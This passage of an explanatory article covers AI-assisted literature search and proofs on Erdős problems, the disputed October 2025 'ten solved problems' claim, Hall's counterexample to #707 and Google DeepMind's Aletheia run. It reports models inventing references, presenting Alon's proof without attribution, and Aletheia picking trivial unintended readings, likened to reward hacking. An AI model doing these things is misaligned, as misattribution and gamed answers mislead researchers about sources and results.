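His argument uses a measure of size called capacity. For a given number of points in a set, the geometric mean of the distances between them has a maximum. As the number of points increases, this maximum falls towards a limit, which is the set's capacity. A disc of radius *r* has capacity *r*, and a straight segment of length *L* has capacity *L*/4.

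If *f* is a monic polynomial of degree *n*, then *E* has capacity 1. The proof uses the function (1/*n*) log |*f*(*z*)| outside *E*. This function is 0 on the boundary of *E*, and because *f* is monic, it is close to log |*z*| far away. For a set of capacity *c*, the corresponding function is close to log |*z*| − log *c* far away, so log *c* = 0 and *c* = 1.

A shape of capacity 1 can be a disc of diameter 2, whose shadow has length 2 in every direction, or a segment of length 4, whose shadow on a perpendicular line is a single point. Pommerenke needed a shape between these extremes, with a fairly long shadow in every direction, and he used a star of five straight arms meeting at equal angles.

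Put the centre of the star at 0 and one arm along the positive real axis, and let *L* be the length of each arm. The map that sends *z* to *z*⁵ multiplies angles by five, so it lays all five arms on top of one another along the segment from 0 to *L*⁵. That segment has capacity *L*⁵/4. Going back from the segment to the star takes the fifth root of the capacity, so the star has capacity *L*/4^(1/5). For this to equal 1, the arms must have length

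*L* = 4^(1/5) ≈ 1.3195.

Now project the star onto a line parallel to one of its arms. The tip of that arm reaches a distance *L* from the centre in one direction. In the other direction, the two arms on the far side each make an angle of 36° with the line, so they reach *L* cos 36°. The arms all meet in the middle, so the shadow has no gaps, and its length is

*L*(1 + cos 36°) ≈ 1.3195 × 1.8090 ≈ 2.387.

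Turning the line through an angle θ between 0° and 36° changes the length to *L*(cos θ + cos(36° − θ)). This rises to about 2.510 at 18° and falls back to 2.387 at 36°, after which the pattern repeats. The smallest shadow is therefore about 2.387, well above 2.

Five is the best number of arms for a regular star of this kind. The smallest shadow is about 2.381 with three arms, exactly 2 with four, and about 2.317 with seven.

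The star itself cannot be *E*, because it has no area and *E* always contains a small disc around each root of the polynomial. Pommerenke handled this with a general theorem on approximating sets by sets of the form |*f*(*z*)| ≤ 1. In this case one can also write down suitable polynomials directly.

The map to *z*⁵ takes a slightly smaller star, with arms of length (4*s*)^(1/5) for some *s* just below 1, to the segment from 0 to 4*s*. For every degree *m*, the monic Chebyshev polynomial for this segment has the smallest maximum absolute value on it of any monic polynomial of that degree, and this maximum is at most 2*s*^*m*.

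Replacing the variable in that polynomial by *z*⁵ gives a monic polynomial of degree 5*m* that satisfies the same bound on the whole star. Since *s* is less than 1, the bound drops below 1 when *m* is large, and *E* then contains the entire shrunken star. The shadow of *E* on any line is therefore at least as long as the shrunken star's. Taking *s* closer to 1 brings the guaranteed length as close to 2.387 as we like.

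A much simpler polynomial answers #1043 in a few lines. Taking *s* = 1/2 and *m* = 1 gives *f*(*z*) = *z*⁵ − 1. Along each arm of a star with arm length 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.149, *z*⁵ is a real number between 0 and 2, so |*z*⁵ − 1| ≤ 1. The set *E* contains this star, so the shadow of *E* on every line is at least 1.149 × 1.809 ≈ 2.078 long.

Pommerenke's 1961 paper gives the result in one sentence on its seventh page. He writes that applying the approximation theorem to the "5-Stern", German for five-pointed star, produces a set whose smallest shadow is longer than 2.386. The only sign that this answers an existing question is a bracketed reference to "Problem 10a" of an earlier paper. His next theorem is that every closed and bounded set of capacity 1 has a shadow shorter than 3.30 on some line. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1043* records both the negative answer and this upper bound.

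The paper was not obscure. It has almost the same title as the 1958 paper, "On metric properties of complex polynomials", and solved several of the other problems posed there. Erdős also mentioned Pommerenke's progress on related questions in his 1961 problem list, so he was an obvious author to check. But the solution to #1043 is easy to miss in the paper, and the review in MathSciNet, a database where mathematicians summarise published work, doesn't mention it, so anyone relying on the review to see which problems Pommerenke had solved would have missed this one.

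Here GPT-5 contributed by picking out the sentence and connecting it to the question. The sentence contains no proof, and the main work on the star is in the German paper that Pommerenke published in 1959. Sawhney and Sellke checked that paper's arguments using GPT-5's translation, but a translation error is very unlikely to have led them to the wrong answer, because the calculation with *z*⁵ − 1 can be done without reading German.

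## October 2025: the claim of ten solved problems, its correction and the dispute over what search is worth

Sawhney and Sellke's search became public through posts on the social network X, about a month before they published a full account. The first posts described it fairly. In a later post, an OpenAI vice president presented solutions from existing papers as solutions to ten unsolved problems.

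### The posts

Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher and former Microsoft vice president, posted first. According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" #339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Bubeck himself put the first "solved" in quotation marks. He later dated the post to 11 October, possibly because of a time zone difference.

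Sellke then wrote that, in the full search, he and Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open", and that GPT-5 had found significant partial progress on eleven others.

The wording had changed by Friday 17 October, when Bubeck announced the ten solutions in a post that 100,000 people viewed, according to *Erdosgate*, Gary Marcus's highly critical account of the episode. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, said GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on eleven more. He added, "They have all been open for decades."

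Bloom replied on 17 October that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that GPT-5 had found existing solutions of which he "personally was unaware", and reminded readers that "open" on his site means only that he knows of no solution. In *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, Landymore also quotes him as saying, "No need to describe it as something it's not!"

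Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoist with his own petard". Both men worked for OpenAI's competitors, but Bloom, who did not, had made the same objection.

Weil's post disappeared. Bubeck deleted his that Saturday and said people had misunderstood him. The following week he published a longer explanation, which Marcus quotes. In it he acknowledged that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion", said he had meant his remark about #339 as "tongue-in-cheek", and accepted that the situation required "a more serious tone".

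### Which wording was accurate

Bubeck's first post was right about the main point, since Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne had published their solution to #339 in 2003. The word "superhuman" was harder to justify, because nobody had compared GPT-5 with a person on the same task.

Sellke's post was accurate too, but it was easy to misread because "finding a solution" in mathematics usually means working one out. The words "listed as open" suggested that the solutions already existed, and an earlier post in the thread had made it clearer that this was a literature search. Readers who knew Bloom's site would probably have understood, but anyone who saw the post on its own could reasonably have taken it as an announcement of ten new proofs.

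Weil kept the ambiguous verb and replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved", which was false for all ten problems. His statement that they had been open for decades was also wrong. Problems #339 and #515 were each open for 23 years (1980 to 2003 and 1961 to 1984), but by October 2025 they had been solved for 22 and 41 years. Problem #1043 was open for only about three years, between the papers of 1958 and 1961.

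Weil also credited GPT-5 with finding the solutions, without mentioning the people who ran the search and checked the papers. Sellke had written that "we" found them using GPT-5.

Marcus did not believe Bubeck's explanation that people had misunderstood him. The earlier post counts somewhat in Bubeck's favour, because he had said publicly a few days before the controversy that #339 was an old result. But as The Decoder points out, this also means he knew what GPT-5 had contributed when he wrote "found solutions". Carelessness seems a better explanation than an attempt to hide the older papers, though it would be carelessness about the fact that determined how important the announcement was.

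### The charge of copying

After the deletions, nobody seriously argued that GPT-5 had proved ten new theorems. The remaining dispute was about how much credit the search deserved.

Parmy Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a newspaper column of 22 October, that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". Landymore compared it to copying someone else's homework. A friend of Marcus compared the announcement to telling your girlfriend you have "figured out" a problem when you have just googled it.

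These descriptions are right that the solutions were other people's work, but "as its own" does not fit what GPT-5 returned. Sawhney told Scientific American that when he asked about #339, "it just told me there was a reference". The search was designed to return references, and Sawhney and Sellke could check the results because GPT-5 gave their sources, which Weil's post left out.

GPT-5 did present someone else's result without a source in another case, the coding problem for which it had invented a forum post. Bubeck and colleagues recount what happened as a warning about attribution. The problem can be stated as finding the smallest number of graphs on the same *n* points such that every group of two or more points contains an odd number of lines from at least one graph.

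GPT-5 had first insisted that the answer was about *n*. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged its arguments, it produced a correct proof that at least *n*/2 graphs are necessary, rounded down if *n* is odd. The proof uses the Chevalley–Warning theorem, and an argument of this type is short:

1. Describe each group of points by *n* variables, one per point, equal to 1 if the point is in the group and 0 if it isn't. The number of lines of a given graph inside the group is then a polynomial of degree 2 in these variables.
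2. Suppose that there are *r* graphs, with 2*r* less than *n*. The theorem implies that the number of groups in which all *r* polynomials are even must itself be even.
3. The empty group and the *n* single points contain no lines, so they account for *n* + 1 such groups. If *n* is even, this is an odd number, so there must be at least one more. It has two or more points and an even number of lines from every graph, which breaks the rule.

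If *n* is odd, leaving out one point gives the bound (*n* − 1)/2. Without using GPT-5, Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction with exactly this many graphs. They were excited to have settled a question they had been curious about for years, until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper.

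Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. That is plausible, though the proof is short enough that the model could have arrived at it independently. In either case, two experts briefly believed a known result was new. Olson's accusation fits this case much better than the ten Erdős problems.

### How much mathematics the search needed

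In his longer explanation, Bubeck said he was excited about how GPT-5 could help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand our existing body of knowledge", not about AI discovering results on its own. Bubeck and colleagues make a stronger claim about #515, #750 and #1043, writing that identifying the papers required GPT-5 to go "far beyond the functionality of a search engine".

The individual cases give this claim mixed support. Only #750 needed a step that was missing from the paper, and that step was easy. The result for #750 was also partial, so it was not one of the ten solutions in the headlines.

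For #339, #515 and #1043, the published account shows that GPT-5 recognised known mathematics in an unfamiliar form, which a keyword search cannot do, but added no new mathematics. Bubeck and colleagues do not describe the other seven solutions in detail.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the phrase "just a search engine" for a different reason. He told Scientific American that in "one or two interactions" a language model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. A search engine could have returned the same paper, but he would have had to know what to search for. These few cases come from his own research rather than the Erdős search, but they show that finding an old theorem can lead directly to a new one.

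The charge that GPT-5 could only repeat existing work was too strong even in 2025. In an August experiment, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, which looks for a function's minimum by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper proved a property for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how quickly the slope can change. A second version had already extended this to 1.75/*L*, the best possible value. After about 17 minutes, GPT-5 Pro proved the property up to 1.5/*L*, using a different method from the second version's. Bubeck checked the proof and checked that the model had not searched the web. He estimates that most experts would have needed a few days. The result was modest, and he tried only one paper.

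### Tao and Gowers on using AI for search

According to The Decoder, Terence Tao saw "isolated examples of progress" on difficult questions, but thought AI could help mathematicians most at the time by speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, with experts still reviewing its output. OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, a profile from March 2026, lists literature search among the tasks he now gives to AI, and quotes him telling a conference that in mathematics and theoretical physics AI "saves more time than it wastes". OpenAI has an obvious interest in publicising that remark, but it is consistent with his comments in October.

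Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, wrote in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues that no language model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research. The first use he listed was checking whether a definition or observation of his was already in the literature. GPT-5 rarely invented references for him, and even the invented ones sometimes led him to real papers.

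Search and proof can be closely connected, as in one of Gowers's examples. He wanted to show that a sequence of functions converges, so he needed a compact set containing them all. In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. He asked GPT-5 about the functions that stay below a particular bell curve and whose Fourier transforms, which describe them in terms of frequencies, also stay below it. In 22 seconds it gave a proof that these functions form a compact set. The proof used the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of. He looked it up, confirmed that it was real, and estimated that he had saved between one and three hours.

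Gowers then asked about wider bell curves, because one of his research students had noticed that the condition was too strict to be useful. GPT-5 gave a false counterexample to the new set's compactness, which fooled him for a while. The functions in it spread out further and further, so no single bell curve stays above all of them. GPT-5 Pro later gave a proof that the set was compact, but the proof relied on a theorem it didn't state. When Gowers asked for more detail, it gave him an invented reference. After he complained, it named a paper that, as far as he could tell, contained exactly the result he needed, but it got the authors wrong.

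Gowers also holds that he should be a co-author with one of his doctoral students only if he has struggled with the problem and found an idea that takes more than standard expertise. A helpful idea that comes more naturally to him than to the student is not enough. He judged that language models could play the part of a knowledgeable supervisor but had not yet met this standard. GPT-5 gave valuable help, but none of the finds that Sawhney and Sellke describe, including the deduction for #750, would meet the standard either.

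### What the word "solve" means

Both sides accept that the papers existed, that they contained the solutions, and that Bloom did not know about them until GPT-5 found them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "solved". In the ordinary sense, Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne had already solved #339, so nobody could be the first to solve it in 2025. On Bloom's site, however, a problem moves from "open" to "solved" when he learns of a solution, whether it is new or 60 years old. The search did produce solved problems in the site's sense. Bubeck made the difference clear in his first post with quotation marks, while Weil claimed in his post that problems had been solved in the ordinary sense, though the evidence supported only the site's sense.

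The sides' one factual disagreement is about how hard the papers were to find. People who joked about googling implied that it was easy. Sawhney's earlier successes with Google partly support that view, but readers of the site had discussed #339 without finding the paper. The difficulty probably varied widely between problems.

By May 2026 the value of the searches was much less controversial. François Charton, an engineer at the AI company Axiom Math, told Physics World that language models had "proven their worth at literature search" (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). By then the models had also solved Erdős problems themselves. Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of #1196, on which mathematicians had worked for 60 years, and it found a proof less than a page long. In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture,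 #90. Quanta Magazine reports that Gowers wrote he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it.

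## October to December 2025: solutions the searches missed and searches that found nothing

In the same month as the dispute over Weil's post, a $1,000 Erdős problem turned out to have a published solution that language models could not find. Alexeev and Mixon (2025) disproved the conjecture, listed as #707, in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*. While preparing the paper, they discovered that Marshall Hall had already disproved it in 1947, about three decades before Erdős first posed it.

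Bloom's site still listed #707 as open when Sawhney and Sellke searched the whole list, and it is not among the ten problems they found solutions to. Their search presumably missed Hall's paper too.

### The question in #707

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set because its differences are 1, 2 and 3, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2.

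A perfect difference set works with remainders. Choose a whole number *v*, called the modulus, and treat two numbers as equal if they leave the same remainder on division by *v*. A set is a perfect difference set modulo *v* if subtracting its members from one another, in both orders, gives every remainder from 1 to *v* − 1 exactly once. The set {1, 2, 4} is one modulo 7:

- 2 − 1 = 1, 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3.
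- 1 − 4 = −3, 2 − 4 = −2 and 1 − 2 = −1, which are 4, 5 and 6 modulo 7.

A set with *q* + 1 members has *q*(*q* + 1) of these differences, so *v* has to be *q*² + *q* + 1. In the example *q* is 2.

Every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set for some modulus. For example, adding 2 and 17 to {1, 5, 15} gives a perfect difference set modulo 21.

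He cared about the conjecture because of what it would imply about infinite Sidon sets. Up to a large number *n*, such a set can have at most about √*n* members. A perfect difference set has about √*v* members, so it practically reaches this limit. If the conjecture were true, one could add a new number to a Sidon set, extend the result to a perfect difference set, and repeat these two steps forever. The resulting infinite set would come close to the limit again and again. The best construction listed on Erdős Problems in December 2025 repeatedly reaches only about 71% of the limit.

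Erdős posed the conjecture in at least 16 papers between 1976 and 1997. In 1980 he called it one of his favourites and offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. The prize version requires *q* to be prime, but in other papers he allowed any *q*. By 1997 he thought the conjecture "perhaps too optimistic".

Alexeev and Mixon, a mathematician at Ohio State University, first generated many perfect difference sets on a computer and checked which small Sidon sets never appeared in them. They then proved that {1, 2, 4, 8} has no extension when *q* is prime, which disproves the prize version, and that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} has no extension for any modulus. The 13 is necessary in the second result because the powers of 2 from 1 to 256, which include {1, 2, 4, 8}, form a perfect difference set modulo 73, where *q* is 8.

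### Why Hall's set has no extension

Hall's counterexample is {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}. Adding 9 to every member leaves the differences unchanged and gives {1, 3, 9, 10, 13}, the form on Bloom's site. Hall turns the question into geometry. Suppose some perfect difference set *B* modulo *v* = *q*² + *q* + 1 contains his five numbers.

1. Treat the *v* remainders as points, and each shifted copy of *B* as a line. Because every difference occurs exactly once in *B*, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines cross at exactly one point. Each line has *q* + 1 points, and each point is on *q* + 1 lines.
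2. Mark every point *x* for which 2*x* is in *B*. Since *v* is odd, each member of *B* is twice exactly one point, so there are *q* + 1 marked points.
3. Write *B* − *c* for the line made by subtracting *c* from every member of *B*. If *c* is marked, this line contains exactly one marked point, namely *c*. If *c* is unmarked, the unmarked points on the line come in pairs: the partner of *p* is the point where the line crosses *B* − *p*. The number of marked points on such a line is therefore odd when *q* is even, and even when *q* is odd.
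4. If *q* is odd, no line contains three marked points. Take any marked point. One line through it has no other marked point, and each of the remaining *q* lines has at least one more. Only *q* other marked points exist, so each of those lines has exactly one of them.
5. If *q* is even, a line with two marked points contains all of them. Suppose that it also had an unmarked point. Each of the *q* + 1 lines through that point has at least one marked point and this line has two, which makes at least *q* + 2, one too many. So every point on the line is marked, and there are *q* + 1 of them.

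Since *B* contains −8, −6, 0 and 4, the points −4, −3, 0 and 2 are marked. The line *B* − 4 contains −4, −3 and 0, because 0, 1 and 4 are in *B*. It has three marked points, so *q* cannot be odd. If *q* is even, the line must also contain the marked point 2, so 6 must be in *B*. But 6 − 0 and 0 − (−6) are both 6, so *B* would have a repeated difference.

The same method works for {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. The points 1, 2 and 4 are marked and lie on the line *B*, so *q* must be even and every member of *B* is marked. Since 8 is marked, 16 is in *B*, which gives a contradiction because 16 − 13 = 4 − 1.

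Hall's set is a counterexample to both the prize version and the general one, so Alexeev and Mixon were not the first to disprove either. Their four-member counterexample to the prize version is smaller than his, though. According to Erdős Problems, Sawin has since proved that every Sidon set of three numbers has an extension. The entry still listed the general question for four numbers as open in December 2025. Mueller had suggested {0, 1, 3, 11} as a possible counterexample because no known construction of perfect difference sets can produce one that contains it.

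### How Hall's paper turned up

Alexeev and Mixon did what they call a reasonably deep literature search before they started, but it missed Hall's result. Language models also failed to find it, "even with substantial prompting that the result indeed exists".

They found Hall's "Cyclic projective planes", published in the *Duke Mathematical Journal*, by accident. They were looking for support for a different conjecture, that the geometry of every perfect difference set obeys Desargues's theorem, a classical result about triangles in perspective. If that conjecture were true, it would have given them another proof of their own theorem. The search led to Hall's paper because he discusses the conjecture on the first page. The counterexample comes later, in a remark after a theorem.

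Alexeev and Mixon suspect that a paywall kept most of the paper out of ChatGPT's training data. They got a hit when they searched Google for an exact passage from the first page, but none when they searched for text from later pages. This evidence is indirect, because Google's index and ChatGPT's training data are different collections. Such a gap in the training data would explain why telling the models that a solution existed did not help.

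Alexeev and Mixon also point out that Hall did not state the result as a theorem. That seems to hinder a language model less than lacking access to the text, since GPT-5 found Pommerenke's answer to #1043, which was just as brief. But there are only two cases to compare, and the difference in outcome may be luck.

Mathematicians with access to the whole paper had missed the connection too. Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* cites Hall's paper two sentences before stating Erdős's conjecture.

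This left Alexeev and Mixon wondering whether Hall's proof had a flaw that specialists knew about. To find out, they had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of both his counterexample and their own. The proof was more than 6,000 lines long and took about a week of full-time work with overtime, spread over a month. It confirmed that Hall was right.

They also had to correct the question, because the existing version of #707 for an arbitrary modulus *v* in Google DeepMind's collection of Lean conjectures accidentally allowed *v* = 0. In that case the problem is about the whole numbers themselves instead of remainders, and every finite Sidon set does have an extension, though an infinite one. A computer could therefore have verified a proof of the opposite answer.

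### Other misses and the record of failures

Tao started a public wiki page that records AI contributions to Erdős problems by type. It lists #330 and #434 as further cases in which AI searches missed a published solution. Searches also missed a published solution to #333, which was found only after an AI system had written its own proof.

A missed solution can be recorded only when someone finds the older paper another way. For #707 that took luck, so the number of recorded misses is a minimum. According to the wiki, people under-report failures, so a success rate calculated from its entries is probably too high.

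Tao (2026) described the cause in a post on 17 January. People and companies have little reason to announce that an AI tool failed on an open problem, and such announcements spread less widely anyway. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for publishing all their results, good and bad, from trying language models on open problems. He put the true success rate on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would mean roughly 6 to 12 successes, and a reader who saw only those could easily overestimate the tools. His figure is for attempts to solve problems, and nobody has published a comparable one for literature searches.

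### Negative searches

After the October search, Bloom and Tao began posting negative searches in the site's discussion threads, which are reports that GPT-5 or another model looked for an existing solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues say Sawhney and Sellke's work partly motivated this. They call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution, and note that it is convenient and anyone can contribute one.

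The reports added to what the site recorded, because readers could not tell from the label "open" who had looked for a solution, or how. A report includes at least the tool used and the date of the search. It can save others from repeating the search, and it gives someone about to spend months on a problem slightly more reason to think the work would be new.

How much a negative search lowers the chance that a published solution exists depends on the share of open listings that already have one and the share of those solutions that a search finds. Nobody knows either number. Suppose, for illustration, that the first is 5% and the second is 50%. Of 1,000 listings, 50 would then have a published solution, and the searches would find 25 of them. The other 975 searches would find nothing, but 25 of those problems would have a published solution. One negative search would therefore lower the chance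 that a solution exists from 5% to 25/975, or about 2.6%.

Other made-up inputs give quite different answers:

| Chance of a published solution before the search | Chance after a negative search, if it finds 20% of existing solutions | If it finds 50% | If it finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

A search that finds nothing adds almost no information about a famous problem, because the chance that an unnoticed solution exists was already close to zero. It is most informative when the question is obscure and the tool misses few existing solutions. A tool that finds only a fifth of them barely changes the estimated chance.

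Running the search again helps only if the second search can find papers that the first could not. If the two were independent, a second negative result would reduce the 2.6% to about 1.3%. But if both tools lack access to the same paper, the chance stays at 2.6% however often people search. The repeated failures on #707 look like an example of this. Asking a specialist, or using a library with access to old journals, may therefore help more than another query to a similar model.

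### What happened to problems with negative searches

Bubeck and colleagues give #689 and #990 as examples of the soft certificate. Both problems later received new solutions.

*Problem #689*, a January 2026 copy of the site's entry, still gives no answer. The problem is whether one can choose a remainder for each prime up to a large number *n* so that each number from 1 to *n* leaves the chosen remainder when divided by at least two of those primes.

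Choosing remainder 0 every time nearly works, because each prime then covers its own multiples. Any number with two different prime factors has two primes covering it, but a prime power such as 8 or 9 has only one, and the number 1 has none. Changing the remainder for 2 from 0 to 1 makes 2 cover 9 as well, but then only 3 covers 6. Stijn Cambie later solved the problem.

Problem #990 is about the directions of a polynomial's roots, seen from 0 in the complex plane. Erdős and Turán had proved a limit on how unevenly these directions can be spread. This limit grows like the square root of the polynomial's degree if a certain measure of the coefficients stays bounded. Erdős asked whether the number of nonzero terms could replace the degree, which would make the limit much stronger for a polynomial of high degree with few terms.

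Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026), a group at OpenAI that included Sawhney and Sellke, showed in April that the answer is no. They constructed polynomials with *N* + 2 nonzero terms, a bounded coefficient measure, and a positive root that occurs *N* + 1 times, so all *N* + 1 copies lie in the same direction. For *N* = 10,000 that is 10,001 roots, whereas the proposed limit would be about 100 times a fixed constant, and the gap widens as *N* grows. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, lists #990 as settled by AI.

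An October 2025 search on #786 also found nothing. *A negative answer to Erdős Problem #786* (2026), written with substantial help from GPT and Claude models, gave a new disproof in September 2026.

New solutions like these give some support to the earlier searches that found nothing, because a claimed solution attracts specialists who may recognise an older result that a search missed. The support is limited because the few solved problems are not a random sample of all the problems for which searches found nothing.

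A search can correctly find no published solution to a problem without showing how close existing work comes to one. For #728, a divisibility question about factorials, a search in December 2025 found no solution, and the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof the next month. Tao wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. Participants in the site's forum then asked Carl Pomerance, who had written one of the related papers. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), he replied on 11 January that modifying his earlier argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote up the extension.

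The December search correctly found no solution to #728, because no published paper had answered it. But a specialist who saw the question could have answered it with an existing method. Tao noted that the AI solution was the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording had accidentally allowed trivial solutions. A literature search can compare papers only with the statement it is given, so if that statement contains a mistake, finding no match is weak evidence that no paper answers the question Erdős meant to ask.

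## December 2025: Google DeepMind's agent works through 700 open listings

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng and colleagues published the results on 29 January 2026. Aletheia could answer a question by citing someone else's proof or by writing its own, whereas Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for references. The team also reported the failed attempts, which people seldom publicise.

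### How Aletheia proposes and checks an answer

Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe three components, each of which makes its own calls to Gemini:

1. The Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier checks it for mistakes.
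3. The Reviser reworks it if necessary.

The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit.

Feng and colleagues made checking a separate step because they had noticed that a model could often find flaws in a finished answer that it had missed while writing. They suggest this may be because training encourages a model to guess or bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

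Aletheia writes and checks its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean. The Verifier's approval is therefore only a language model's judgement, which can be wrong.

Aletheia can also search Google and read web pages. Without search, the underlying model often invented references. In a question about knots, for example, it relied on a theorem from a nonexistent journal article, complete with volume and page numbers. Internet access alone did not solve the problem, but extensive training in using search made invented titles and authors much rarer. The model still sometimes cited real papers for results they do not contain. One answer attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not include it, an error a reader can catch only by opening the paper.

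### From 700 problems to 13 answers

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Answers graded as correct or incorrect | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

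A team of mathematicians first went through the 212 answers. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they aimed to narrow the set quickly, even if some of their judgements were less reliable. They had essentially finished by 21 December. A smaller group of specialists then checked the remaining answers carefully and corrected minor errors in some. When a proof was correct but they could not tell whether it was new, they consulted outside experts.

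Because Aletheia checked its own work, the mathematicians didn't have to read answers to 488 problems. But its Verifier still approved more than twice as many flawed answers as technically correct ones. Aletheia did much better on a set of PhD-level exercises, where more than 82% of the answers it returned were correct. That test used a January 2026 model, which Feng and colleagues describe as substantially stronger than the November 2025 model used for the Erdős problems, so the difference is not only due to the difficulty of the problems.

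The 50 unintended answers had valid proofs, but they relied on readings that missed Erdős's point and often made the question trivial. According to Feng and colleagues, when the wording is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see immediately that it is not the intended one. They compare this to "reward hacking", in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught these misreadings, as the faulty Lean version of #707 showed.

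The 13 answers include both new proofs and references to old ones, which are different achievements, so 1.9% (13 of 700) is not Aletheia's success rate. Its success rate at finding references would depend on how many of the listed problems already had a published solution, which nobody knows. The count of 13 may also be too low, since non-specialists could have rejected some correct answers in the first round.

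A more useful figure for someone deciding whether to read an answer from Aletheia is 13 out of the 200 graded answers, or 6.5%. Aletheia apparently worked out eight proofs itself, including those that turned out to be known, which is 1.1% of the 700 listings. This is consistent with Tao's estimate of "a percentage point or two" for attempts to solve Erdős problems.

### The four categories

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 answers by where the solution came from. They reclassified one problem, #935, in a revision of 5 February.

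| Category | Meaning | January | February | Problems in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found what seems to be the first correct solution | 2 | 2 | #652, #1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Aletheia was apparently the first to solve one part of a problem with several parts | 3 | 2 | #654, #1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia wrote a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one | 3 | 4 | #397, #659, #935, #1089 |
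| Literature identification | Aletheia found an existing solution | 5 | 5 | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

The February abstract still gives five new solutions and eight earlier ones, but the body of the paper lists four new and nine earlier. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* also counts four new solutions. The team's experts thought none of the four would be enough for a research paper on its own, though Aletheia and several mathematicians later generalised the solution to #1051, and the result became a paper.

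The boundary between a new solution and a search result is not sharp. Feng and colleagues describe the answer to #652, one of the two complete new solutions, as an immediate reduction to the literature. The problem concerns *n* points in the plane, *k* of which each have fewer than *a*√*n* different distances to the other points. The question is whether *a* must grow as *k* does.

Aletheia's argument is as follows:

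1. Around each of the *k* points, draw every circle that passes through another point of the set. There are fewer than *ka*√*n* circles in all.
2. Each of the other *n* − *k* points lies on one circle around each of the *k* centres. This gives at least (*n* − *k*)*k* cases of a point lying on a circle.
3. A theorem that Pach and Sharir published in 1998 limits the number of such cases. For large *n*, it implies that *k* is at most a constant times (*ka*)^(4/5) + 1.
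4. Therefore *a* must grow at least as fast as *k*^(1/4), and the answer is yes.

Aletheia's idea was right, but it attributed the theorem to a 1992 paper by the same two mathematicians, and the team could find no such result there. Aletheia also gave the wrong exponents. The argument still worked when the team substituted the 1998 theorem. While the team was writing its paper, someone else announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro that used a similar argument with a more recent theorem.

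The partial solution to #654 is more self-contained. Erdős asked whether, among *n* points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on one axis, at plus and minus powers of 3, and half on the other, at plus and minus powers of 2. Each point is equally far from the two points in any plus-minus pair on the other axis, so no point has as many as 3*n*/4 different distances. Erdős also asked a version in which no three points may lie on a line. This arrangement breaks that rule, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

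### #591: a special case of a known theorem

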